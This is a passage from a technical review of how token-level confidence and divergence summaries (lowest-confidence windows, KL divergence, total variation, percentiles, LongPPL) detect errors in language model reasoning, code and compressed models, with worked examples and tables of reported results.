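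This takes far fewer continuations than testing every token. For a 500-token response with ten fragile positions, running 64 continuations from each of two tokens per position takes 1,280 continuations, compared with 32,000 for the full search. But 64 continuations per token are enough to detect only large effects. To measure a difference of five percentage points when success is around 50%, with a 95% margin of error no larger than that difference, we would need about 770 continuations from each token. If the model always decodes greedily, one continuation from each token is enough to determine what happens to that response.

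*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute because it doesn't generate continuations. It blanks out one token in a finished response and measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the final answer with and without that token. If the divergence is close to zero, removing the token barely affects the probability of any answer. Because the later text stays in place, a wrong digit that the model has already copied into the next line could look unimportant even though it decided the result. The method can help narrow down a long list of positions, but showing that a flip would change the answer still requires continuations from both tokens.

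## Do a response's least confident tokens show that it is wrong?

Running continuations from every suspicious token takes a lot of compute. Measuring a model's confidence in its own response takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes. The average confidence over a response can help us estimate whether the answer is right, but a short uncertain passage barely changes that average. Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token solution and chooses its method in a 50-token passage. If the average token probability is 50% in that passage and 95% in the rest, the passage lowers the overall mean by less than half a percentage point.

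If the model chose the wrong method in that passage, a score based on the least confident part of the response would signal the error much more clearly than an average would. This works only if wrong responses contain low-confidence passages that right ones lack. A right response can have them too, perhaps because the model was choosing between equally good wordings, and a wrong response may have none.

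### Scoring the weakest part

The table compares three invented responses of 20 tokens. In the even response, every token has a probability of 0.892. The scattered and bunched responses each have 16 tokens at 0.99 and four at 0.5. Those four tokens are five places apart in the scattered response and next to each other in the bunched one.

| Response | Mean | Mean of the lowest 10% | Lowest window of four tokens |
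|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Scattered | 0.892 | 0.50 | 0.868 |
| Bunched | 0.892 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mean of the lowest 10% is the average of the two smallest of the 20 probabilities. The lowest window is the smallest average probability over any four consecutive tokens. All three responses have the same overall mean. The lowest 10% separates the even response from the other two, but only the lowest window shows whether the uncertain tokens are scattered or bunched together.

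Fu and colleagues use windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens in their method, DeepConf, which gives confident attempts more weight in a vote and can discard those with low scores. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the other DeepConf scores, including the average of the lowest 10% of windows and the average over the end of the response.

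These scores are still averages, but over fewer tokens. Twenty doubtful tokens make up 4% of a 512-token window and 1% of a 2,048-token window. It isn't clear how much window length matters in practice. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the lowest-10% score worked about equally well over a wide range of lengths for two small models on competition mathematics, with 128 tokens best or nearly best. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found on three benchmarks that the same score performed worse as the windows grew, then improved again as they grew further.

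DeepConf computes its score from the most likely tokens at each position, so it doesn't use the probability of the token the model wrote, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model gives one digit a 98% probability and sampling happens to pick another, the position still gets a high score. This gap matters because sampled tokens that weren't the model's first choice were heavily overrepresented among the cliffs that Ko and colleagues found.

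Fu and colleagues scored each attempt by its least confident window, kept the most confident 10% of attempts, and took a vote among their answers. Accuracy rose in 12 of 20 combinations of model and mathematics contest, by up to 9.38 percentage points, and fell in the other eight, by up to 4.69. Across all 20, it rose by an average of 1.22 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare cases where confidence was concentrated on a wrong answer, and describe keeping the top 90% as the safe choice.

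Voting tests the score only indirectly, though. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five attempts share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the one right attempt scores 2. The score ranks the right attempt above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2. Comparing the scores of right and wrong responses is a more direct test.

### Nine models on six benchmarks

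Pathak and colleagues made this comparison with nine open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote 16 responses to every problem. A response's score was the average probability of its least probable tokens, and the researchers varied the share of tokens they included from 5% to 40%. They measured

separation = (mean score of right responses − mean score of wrong responses) / spread,

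where the spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances.

Scores from the least confident 5% to 15% of tokens separated right from wrong responses most strongly. Separation peaked at 10%, where it averaged 1.498 and the gap between the mean scores of right and wrong responses averaged 0.081. Both figures fell steadily beyond 15% as more easy tokens entered the average, which is what the dilution argument predicts.

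However, both figures are averages of absolute values, so a model that is more confident when it is wrong still counts as well separated. In the results for each model and benchmark, wrong responses had the higher confidence in 24 of the 54 combinations, including all six benchmarks for both Gemma-7B and Phi-4. (The absolute separations in those results average about 3.8, not 1.498, so the two calculations must differ somehow, but the signs are clear.) The least confident 10% of tokens do carry information about correctness, but we need some marked answers from the same model and task to know whether a high score suggests a right answer or a wrong one.

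Keeping only the most confident tenth of responses, pooled across problems, raised average accuracy for six of the nine models and lowered it for three. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 70.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and fell from 27.9% to 15.1% for Gemma-7B.

Part of the problem is that some of the least probable tokens, such as "messed" and "misunderstood", appear alongside real confusion, while others, such as "Okay" and "Alright", are just interchangeable ways to begin a sentence.

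Padding can also distort the score. Phi-4-Reasoning sometimes solved a problem and then wrote "We'll produce answer" over and over for thousands of characters. Repeated tokens are very predictable, and they make the response longer, so the lowest 10% includes more tokens. Suppose a 300-token solution has 60 tokens with a confidence of 0.4 and the rest at 0.99. The lowest 10% is 30 tokens, and their average is 0.4. If the model adds 2,000 repeated tokens at 0.99, the lowest 10% becomes 230 tokens, only 60 of them at 0.4, and the average rises to 0.84. If the score were instead averaged over a short window covering a doubtful passage, the average would stay low.

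Pathak and colleagues ranked the nine models by the quality of the reasoning in their most confident responses. The ranking was almost the same whether they selected those responses by the least confident part or by average log probability over the full text (rank correlation 0.983).

### Wrong answers or hard questions?

A score can seem to detect errors when it only separates hard questions from easy ones. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model gets nine of ten attempts right on one question and one of ten right on another. Every attempt at the easier question scores 1, and every attempt at the harder one scores 0. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, and 0.5 is chance level. Across all 20 attempts the AUROC is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5 because all ten attempts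 tie.

Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in real responses from five models. They measured confidence as the top token's lead over the twentieth, averaged over the response. The AUROC was 0.80 when they pooled all questions, but only 0.58 for pairs of responses to the same question. Over 99% of the pooled pairs came from different questions, so the weak same-question result barely affects the pooled figure. Pathak and colleagues also pooled responses to different problems within each benchmark, so some of the separation they found between correct and incorrect responses may reflect problem difficulty.

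The information about which response is right was concentrated near the end. With every question counted equally, the AUROC for responses to the same question was 0.615 using the whole response and 0.633 using only the final answer's tokens. In a vote among 256 responses, weighting each response by its confidence over its last 500 tokens raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7%, compared with 79.5% when the weights were based on the whole response. These gains are small, but where the uncertainty occurs seems to matter, as well as how large it is.

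### Programs that fail with confidence

Generated code is a good test case because running a program against a set of tests shows clearly whether it passes or fails. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared passing and failing programs from four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results converted to Pathak and colleagues' measure of separation. Each cell gives the value for the mean over all tokens, then for the lowest 10%. A negative value means the failing programs had higher confidence.

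| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.21 | −0.43 / −0.81 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.17 |
| OpenCoder | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
| QwenCoder | 0.38 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.40 | −0.40 / −0.67 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ both consist of short functions. On HumanEval+, the lowest 10% separates passing from failing programs better than the mean for all four models. Even at the best value, 0.66, the passing program would score higher in only about 68% of pairs of one passing and one failing program, if the scores were normally distributed. On MBPP+, the lowest 10% is slightly worse than the mean for three of the four models.

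BigCodeBench has longer instructions and tasks that use many software libraries. On this benchmark, CodeLlama's and QwenCoder's failing programs instead have higher confidence than their passing ones, and the gap is larger among the lowest-probability tokens. The lowest 10% of tokens in CodeLlama's programs had an average probability of 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones. Keeping only the 10% of programs with the highest mean confidence would have left no working programs from either model, although 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs and 8.2% of QwenCoder's passed. On MBPP+, the same filter would have raised CodeLlama's pass rate from 46.0% to 65.8%.

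Repetition like Phi-4-Reasoning's is one possible cause of the reversal. For both models, the lowest-10% scores of failing programs vary about twice as much as those of passing programs, which would fit with a group of failing programs having extremely high confidence scores.

A program can also fail without any low-confidence passage. In one of Rathnasuriya and Yang's examples, the task was to compare every pair of elements in a list, but the failing program compared only neighbouring elements. The model's confidence in it was close to its confidence in a program that passed. Code often compares neighbouring elements, so each token probably followed naturally from the one before, and the mistake was in the choice of algorithm.

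More elaborate measures didn't solve the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 measures of uncertainty on the two sets of short functions, including some that compare several attempts at the same program. The best AUROC for each model and benchmark was between 0.60 and 0.70, and the measure that achieved it varied.

### Corrections that the model didn't make

A model that corrects text can make an error by leaving a wrong token unchanged. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model to correct machine translations from English into Sinhala. They compared each of the 20,784 tokens it generated for a set of literary texts with the machine translation and with a professional translator's correction.

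| What the model did | Share of tokens | Mean probability | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept what the translator kept | 64.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Kept what the translator changed | 29.0% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Changed what the translator kept | 5.2% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Made the translator's change | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The model was less confident where it changed something, whether or not the change was right. Of the tokens it left unchanged, 31% should have been corrected, but these had the same mean probability as correct copies. About 85% of these missed corrections had a probability above 0.9, so a search for low-confidence tokens would be unlikely to find them.

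Some missed corrections were not errors, since an automated classification of 200 samples labelled 49.5% of the translators' changes to these texts as purely stylistic. But the probabilities of missed corrections and correct copies still overlapped when Wijesiri and colleagues used much poorer machine translations, where translators mostly fixed real mistakes. The mean probability there was 0.86 for missed corrections and 0.90 for correct copies, a difference too small to help much in judging a single token.

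### Doubt that does no harm

Conversely, a correct response can have many uncertain positions. In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that uses one model, Qwen3-4B, as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the correct answer in its prompt and supplies target probabilities for every token, while the student is given only the problem. To find out when the teacher's preferences would mislead the student, they took responses in which the student had reached the right answer, found positions where the teacher's probability was spread over several tokens, inserted the teacher's preferred alternatives, and let the student continue.

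The student could still reach the right answer at 271 of the 279 positions, but the continuations mostly failed at the other eight. How early a position came in the response best predicted whether it was one of those eight, with an AUROC of 0.83. None of the four measures of local uncertainty did better than 0.57.

With only eight positions, the 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from 0.66 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues had also selected the positions for high entropy, which left less variation in entropy to use for prediction. The finding that 97% of such uncertain positions were harmless is better supported, and it helps explain why a low minimum is weak evidence that a response is wrong.

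### Doubt that ends early and doubt that lasts

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, propose that wrong responses develop in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early and stays on it. In persistent uncertainty, the model remains unsure which path to take throughout the response.

To tell them apart, the researchers took the first 128 tokens of each response, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. For each length, they calculated the mean and maximum of five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the difference between the top two probabilities. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these figures whether the answer was wrong. They classed a combination of model and dataset as committed if the classifier did better with one of the shorter extracts than with the whole response, and as persistent if it did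 best with the whole response.

Thoria and colleagues classified 14 of the 23 combinations as committed and nine as persistent. They report that the framework's predictions held in 20 of 23 cases, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because the 14 committed cases were bound to agree. They called a combination committed if an early extract beat the whole response, which is also what the framework predicts for committed combinations. Picking the best of up to six lengths also favours the extracts by chance. The pooled advantage was only 0.013 on PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for finding failures without raising false alarms, and the 95% interval included zero for most of the committed combinations. The two patterns may well exist, but this experiment doesn't show that they are sharply distinct.

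If both kinds of failure exist, they need different summaries. A committed failure with some early uncertainty resembles the bunched response in the first table, so the mean dilutes the uncertainty but the lowest window still shows it. Persistent uncertainty resembles the scattered response, where the mean combines evidence from the whole text and a minimum discards most of it. Neither summary helps when the model takes a wrong path without any uncertainty, as it may have done with the program that compared only neighbouring elements.

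Generating several attempts and checking whether they agree is often a better test. On graduate-level science questions, Thoria and colleagues had three models make 15 attempts each. Agreement among the attempts predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the uncertainty within one attempt. Using both added 0.026 to 0.045, but the intervals for these gains included zero. Agreement can also mislead, because a model that has settled on a wrong approach may give the same wrong answer every time.

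### Using a stronger model to find confident errors

*TIP* sorts the positions in a small model's responses by the small model's entropy and by the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of a stronger model.

| | Stronger model agrees | Stronger model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Small model uncertain | Probably right but unsure | Unsure and possibly wrong |
| Small model confident | Probably right (40–47% of positions) | Confident and possibly wrong (3–15%) |

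The two uncertain groups together make up 40% to 52% of positions. Entropy can't separate the two confident groups, since it is low in both. *TIP* therefore rescales entropy and divergence to run from 0 to 1 and combines them as

score = h + d − hd,

where *h* is the entropy and *d* the divergence. A position with *h* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8 scores 0.05 + 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.81, although its entropy alone would put it near the bottom of the list. If the stronger model agreed and *d* were 0.02, the score would be 0.07. The paper's examples of confident disagreement include an arithmetic mistake that the small model made with almost no uncertainty.

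The experiments measured how much a small model learns from these positions, not how often it was wrong at them. A Qwen model trained only on the 10% of tokens with the strongest confident disagreement scored 76.1 on a competition mathematics benchmark, compared with 76.7 after training on every token. On a travel-planning benchmark, training on the top 20% scored 12.6, compared with 11.7 for all tokens. One confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a whole plan, which may explain why training on only these tokens scored higher there.

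Disagreement doesn't prove that the small model is wrong. The stronger model may be wrong, or it may just word the same thing differently, as in just over half of the differences between the two models in the *R2R* experiment. The method also needs a stronger model with the same vocabulary, which the best available model doesn't have. When one exists, it can score a finished response in a single pass and produce a short list of confident positions that a search for low confidence would miss.

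## Which divergence and which summary make concentrated failures visible?

Most evaluators report one or two summary numbers and rarely list suspicious positions. Whether a few bad positions can change a summary number depends on how much a single position can add to it.

Suppose a changed model differs from its reference at 10 positions in 1,000. At each of them, the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the text continues with the first. In the mild case, the changed model gives the two tokens 0.40 and 0.60. In the severe case, it gives the first token a probability of one in a million and the second token the rest.

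| Average over 1,000 positions | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | 99% | 99% |
| Total variation | 0.0011 | 0.0051 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.00025 | 0.064 |
| Rise in cross-entropy (nats) | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The top token flips at all ten positions in both cases, so agreement is the same. One position can lower average agreement by at most a thousandth, and it can raise average total variation by no more than that. KL divergence and cross-entropy have no upper limit, and in the severe case the ten positions alone raise perplexity by 14%. A rare failure can therefore dominate an unbounded measure but tends to have little effect on a bounded one.

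Because KL divergence has no upper bound, it is also awkward to compute. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) points out that software can return infinity if it rounds a tiny probability down to zero. For models compressed to 8 bits, converting the logits to bfloat16 before the calculation caused errors of 31% to 124% in the reported divergence.

### Why flips grow with the square root of KL divergence

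Felicio measured KL divergence, total variation and the flip rate at the same positions for 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included rounding the weights, setting many of them to zero (pruning), removing whole layers and adding random noise. The five sets of text were answers to grade-school mathematics problems, answers to multiple-choice questions, a mix of mathematics and questions translated into Portuguese, Wikipedia passages continued by the models, and original Wikipedia text.

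For any one model on any one set of text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of the mean KL divergence. The square root arises because KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and positive for a shift in either direction, so it grows with the square of the shift when shifts are small. For example, suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. If the changed model shifts the gap between their logits by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.00125 nats. If it shifts the gap by 0.2, the divergence is 0.005 nats, four times as large.

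The number of flips grows with the shift itself. Doubling the shift puts gaps up to twice as wide within reach, and about twice as many positions have gaps that small. Half of the shifts favour the token that was already ahead, so

flip rate ≈ ½ × (share of positions per nat of gap, near zero) × (average size of the shift).

In the Wikipedia passages from the batching experiment, 4.3% of gaps were below 0.05 nats, a density of 0.86 per nat. An average shift of 0.1 nats should therefore flip about ½ × 0.86 × 0.1 = 4.3% of the tokens. The median flip rate Felicio measured on each of the five sets of text was within 9% of the rate predicted this way.

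The number of changed tokens rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence from 8 bits per weight down to about 3, but the relation deviates under larger disturbances. An improvement therefore lowers KL divergence by a larger percentage than it lowers the number of changed tokens. For example, some Gemma 3 models were trained with simulated rounding so that they would lose less when compressed. Their KL divergence from the original model was 29% to 57% of what ordinary rounding caused, but they had 55% to 77% as many changed tokens. This is close to the 54% to 75% given by the square roots of 0.29 and 0.57.

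### What happens when KL divergence is averaged first

The square root applies at each position, but a published mean KL divergence is averaged before any root is taken. Averaging first gives a different result when the divergence varies across positions.

If every position has a divergence of 0.01 nats, the mean divergence is 0.01 nats and the mean of the square roots is 0.1. If instead 1% of positions have a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none, the mean divergence is still 0.01 nats, but the mean of the square roots is only 0.01. With Felicio's typical conversion, about 5% of positions would flip in the even case and about 0.5% in the concentrated case. The concentrated case could never have more than 1% flips, because the other 99% of positions haven't changed.

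A reader who sees only the mean of 0.01 can't tell these cases apart, and would expect too many changed tokens in the concentrated one. Dividing the mean of the square roots by the square root of the mean measures how evenly the divergence is spread. This ratio is 1 in the even case and 0.1 in the concentrated one. Felicio found a median ratio of 0.75 on original Wikipedia text and 0.38 on the mathematics answers, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. A mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats therefore corresponds to about 4.6% flips on the Wikipedia text and slightly under 2% on the mathematics.

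Mean KL divergence gives little warning of flips at fragile positions, as noted earlier, but it gives a few drastic reversals more weight than a count of flips would. A flip between two nearly tied tokens, such as "all" and "the" in the four-word example, adds about 0.015 nats to the total before averaging. A position where the reference was certain of a token and the changed model gives it 5% adds 3 nats, as much as 200 of those near-tie flips, but still counts as one flip. A reader can't tell from the mean how many reversals of each kind produced it.

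### Total variation and the number of changed tokens

Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to a small shift at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of flip rate to mean total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.02 suggests that about 2% of the top tokens changed.

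The case of only two tokens, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, shows why the ratio is near 1. A small shift *s* in the gap changes the total variation by *p*(1 − *p*)*s*, which is 0.25*s* at an exact tie and 0.05*s* when the split is 95 to 5. If gaps of all sizes were equally common, these contributions would add up to ½ × (positions per nat of gap) × *s*, which is also the formula for the flip rate. In real text, small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also move, which lowers it. These two effects roughly cancel, but this is only an empirical regularity and could fail for an unusual kind of change.

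The number of flipped tokens matches the summed total variation, even though the two totals are spread differently across positions. Tokens flip only at near-ties, while every uncertain position adds a little to total variation. Average total variation is therefore a good guide to how many tokens changed, but it doesn't show which ones.

Felicio tested how reliable the two divergences were by taking pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counting how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence.

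| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and text | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is therefore fine for ranking copies of one model on one text by how many tokens they change. It can also be a fair guide to accuracy in that setting. *QDA* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for better ways to compress a model. There, mean KL divergence on finished responses put 82% of pairs of compressed versions in the same order as their accuracy did, compared with 73% for an error measured layer by layer. Comparing KL figures from different reports is less reliable.

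To test the relations further, Felicio wrote down five predictions before scoring any Python programs, then checked them on eight of the models. Two held for all eight. Flips still grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05. The other three predictions concerned the conversion from KL divergence to flips, and each failed for at least half of the models. One of these, that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common curve, failed for all eight, with deviations of up to 43%. Pruning half of the weights spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than most other methods did, so the same mean KL divergence came with more flips.

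Total variation succeeded partly because the prediction allowed a wide range of ratios, from 0.76 to 1.29. A second test on three new models used a narrower range, and two of the models fell below it on code, one with a median ratio of 0.91. Still, when Felicio used one set of text to predict the flips on another, these models' median errors ranged from 10% to 16% with total variation and from 34% to 53% with KL divergence.

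Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, subtract total variation from 1 and call the result the expected acceptance rate, so a mean total variation of 0.01 becomes 99%. The name comes from speculative decoding, where a faster draft model proposes several tokens and the main model keeps them up to the first one it rejects. Speculative decoding is one of the few uses where the number of changed tokens is the relevant measure. In Felicio's tests with real serving software, total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%, whereas KL divergence was off by up to 5% on mathematics and about 20% on code.

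In a larger set of 43 model pairs, even predictions based on the exact flip rate were too high every time, by about two percentage points. The calculation assumed that disagreements were independent, but the real ones came in clusters, which no average over positions can show.

### What a small total variation rules out

A flip requires a total variation of at least half the leader's lead in probability, so the mean total variation does limit how many flips can occur where the reference model had a clear favourite. If the mean is 0.002, at most 0.8% of positions can have a total variation of 0.25 or more, because 0.8% × 0.25 already equals the mean. So at most 0.8% of positions can be flips where the leader was ahead by 0.5 or more.

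In general, for any lead *h*,

flip rate ≤ (share of positions with a lead below *h*) + 2 × (mean total variation) / *h*.

The bound held for every copy that Felicio checked, but it is loose. The median copy had only 16% of the flips that the bound allows. The bound also still allows many flips in a long text, because 0.8% of 10,000 tokens is 80 flips against a clear favourite.

We still can't infer the damage from the number of flips alone. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on mathematics answers, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while pruning with Wanda, which also factors in the size of each weight's input activations, raised it by 4.8 points. Flips can also be harmless. When Helcig and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B to an average of 5.7 bits per weight, 1.9% of the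 top tokens changed in 15 sample responses, and they found only changes of style, such as synonyms and punctuation.

### When the worst positions are the wrong ones to watch

Averages can hide a few bad positions, but Guo and colleagues found two cases where looking at the worst losses instead would have been a mistake.

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was first trained on 120 invented facts, with 20 phrasings of each for training and 10 others for testing. Accuracy peaked after the fourth of 12 passes over the training data.

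| | After 4 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (nats) | 0.216 | 0.346 |
| Median loss (nats) | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 95th percentile of loss (nats) | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Wrong answers | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Mean loss rose by 60%, which would normally suggest serious overtraining, but the share of wrong answers rose by only three percentage points. Over all 12 passes, the share of wrong answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the median loss, 0.27 with the mean and −0.09 with the 99th percentile.

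The highest losses came mostly from fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____". The model tended to predict a question mark there, so it gave the right name a tiny probability, although it could name the place when asked in other ways. These were real failures to follow a format, but they were little evidence of what the model had learned.

However, the median is not a safe replacement. It kept falling after the fourth pass while the number of wrong answers rose, so choosing the version with the lowest median would have picked the last one. Choosing by the mean or the 95th percentile would have picked the best one. The mean rose along with wrong answers after the fourth pass, although it exaggerated the damage. The median's high correlation probably comes mostly from the first few passes, when wrong answers fell from about 27% and every summary improved.

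The second case is a better argument for the median. Guo and colleagues trained small student models to imitate a teacher of the same size on simple children's stories. Some students learned from the teacher's full distribution, and others from only its 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens at each position. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded 200 story continuations by each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Grade |
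|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student trained on only five tokens per position had the worst mean loss but got the best grade. Its lead over the student trained on all tokens is statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher is not. It learned nothing about the tokens left out, so it does very badly whenever a test story continues with an unusual word. Its loss was above 10 nats at 2.9% of positions, compared with 0.4% for the teacher. Those positions add at least 0.29 nats to its mean loss, which is only 0.27 nats higher than the teacher's.

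But a model writing its own story can use a common word where another author chose an unusual one, and in this test it could sample only from its own 40 most likely tokens anyway. The grades therefore depended on typical positions. If the task had been to write specific rare names, the tail would have been the right place to look. A median can't show that kind of failure, because it doesn't change when the positions above it get worse.

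Guo and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, learning rate or length of training. Among these models, mean loss predicted the grades almost perfectly (correlation −0.98). The mean and median ranked 96% of pairs in the same order, compared with 51% in the group that included the students. Computing both takes no extra effort, and if they rank two models differently, the loss distributions differ in shape and the choice of summary matters.

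### Choosing positions by what they require

A percentile ranks positions by loss. LongPPL, the key-token perplexity that Fang and colleagues proposed, instead selects positions where prediction depends on distant context. A separate, stronger model chooses these key tokens by comparing its predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last 4,096 tokens. The full text must raise a key token's log probability by more than 2 nats, and the token's probability given the full text must be above *e*⁻², or about 14%. On a lookup task with known answer tokens, the first condition alone classified 85.6% of tokens correctly, and both together classified 98.2%.

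Fang and colleagues compared this all-or-nothing selection with a graded version, which counts every token but gives more weight to those that depend on distant text. The table shows how perplexity correlates with scores on three long-text benchmarks. A value near −1 is best, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | Graded weights | Key tokens only |
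|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.85 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.83 |

The graded version probably does worse because the low-weight tokens dilute the high-weight ones. If a tenth of the tokens had a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1, that tenth would have only 36% of the total weight. Graded weights were more useful in training, where they raised one model's accuracy on LongEval from 24% to 46%. This improvement is better evidence that the selected tokens matter for this ability than a correlation is.

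Later work supports the criticism of averaging over all tokens. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) finds that training loss correlates only slightly with ability on long texts. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tests an older Llama model on arithmetic in texts four times longer than those it was trained on. A standard adjustment for longer texts cut the model's perplexity from over 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the answer tokens alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give.

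LongPPL has become common, and *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) adds a control by also computing perplexity on tokens that barely depend on distant text. If only LongPPL improves, the model is getting better at using distant text rather than just at predicting text in general. LongPPL becomes unreliable when a text has few key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten because their scores sometimes jump to enormous values.

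LongPPL also works only for the failure it targets. A wrong digit in a calculation may depend entirely on the previous line, and LongPPL would then leave it out. The 14% condition removes many positions where even the stronger model is uncertain.

### Percentiles, maxima and agreement for compressed models

People who publish compressed models usually don't know which tokens will matter, so they report several general summaries. llama.cpp prints percentiles of the change in the correct token's probability, along with the share of positions where the top token stayed the same. According to its documentation, if the largest falls and rises are about equal, compression has mostly added noise, but if the falls are much larger, the model has become worse. In the Llama 3 8B example, the largest falls were about twice the size of the largest rises, so by this rule compression made the model worse.

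A percentile can reveal a failure only if enough positions fail. The 99th percentile is the value that 1% of positions exceed. If 0.5% of positions go wrong, that value may hardly move, however severe the errors are. The 99.9th percentile would reflect them, but in a test of 10,000 tokens it depends on about ten positions. The maximum depends on a single position and tends to rise with the amount of text tested, so maxima from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

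The tail of the KL divergence distribution often leads to the same conclusion as the mean. *ApexQuant* (2026) reports both the mean and the 99.9th percentile, and the best two compression methods were the same by either measure in seven of eight comparisons. But the tail can differ more between models than the mean does. With one 4-bit method, mean KL divergence was about twice as high for TinyLlama as for Phi-1.5 (0.116 and 0.059 nats), while the 99.9th percentile was nearly four times as high (2.51 and 0.66 nats).

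More summaries don't necessarily make it easier to choose a model. In *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a publisher of compressed models lists perplexity, KL divergence and top-token agreement, but cautions that KL divergence "is not everything" and perplexity is even less so. Nikolić and colleagues tried other summaries on the 17 Qwen versions for which mean KL divergence had failed to predict benchmark scores. The median, the 90th percentile and top-token agreement did no better, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.03, and the 99th percentile reached only −0.11. With so few versions, a modest true correlation could have gone unnoticed, but none of these summaries is likely to be a reliable way to pick the best version.

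They explain the result with a simple identity. If *V* of *N* answers change between right and wrong, and a fraction *f* of those changes are improvements, then

new score = old score + *V*(2*f* − 1)/*N*.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers change. If half of the changes are improvements, the score stays the same, and if 30% are, it falls by 2.4 percentage points. In the group of 17, KL divergence correlated strongly with *V* (0.94) but hardly at all with *f* (−0.14). Focusing on the largest divergences can't fix this, because a large shift in a token distribution may be towards the right answer.

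Small differences may also be noise. *SHq* (2026) therefore doesn't interpret differences in KL divergence below about 3% between single versions, or differences in the expected acceptance rate below 0.19 percentage points for models compressed to 2 or 3 bits.

Splitting a summary by the reference model's certainty reveals more than adding another percentile. Helcig and colleagues compared two ways of rounding Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, using either a grid of values centred on zero or a grid fitted to the actual range of the weights. The centred grid caused more flips at every level of entropy, but the ratio was largest at the lowest entropies, where the reference model was most confident and the centred grid caused up to three times as many. An overall flip rate would have shown that the centred grid was worse, but not how the ratio varied with entropy.

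| Summary | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy or perplexity | Overall fit to a text, including rare but enormous losses | Small changes at a few positions; whether a rise comes from many positions or a few |
| Median loss | How the model does at typical positions | Any failure confined to positions that already had above-median loss |
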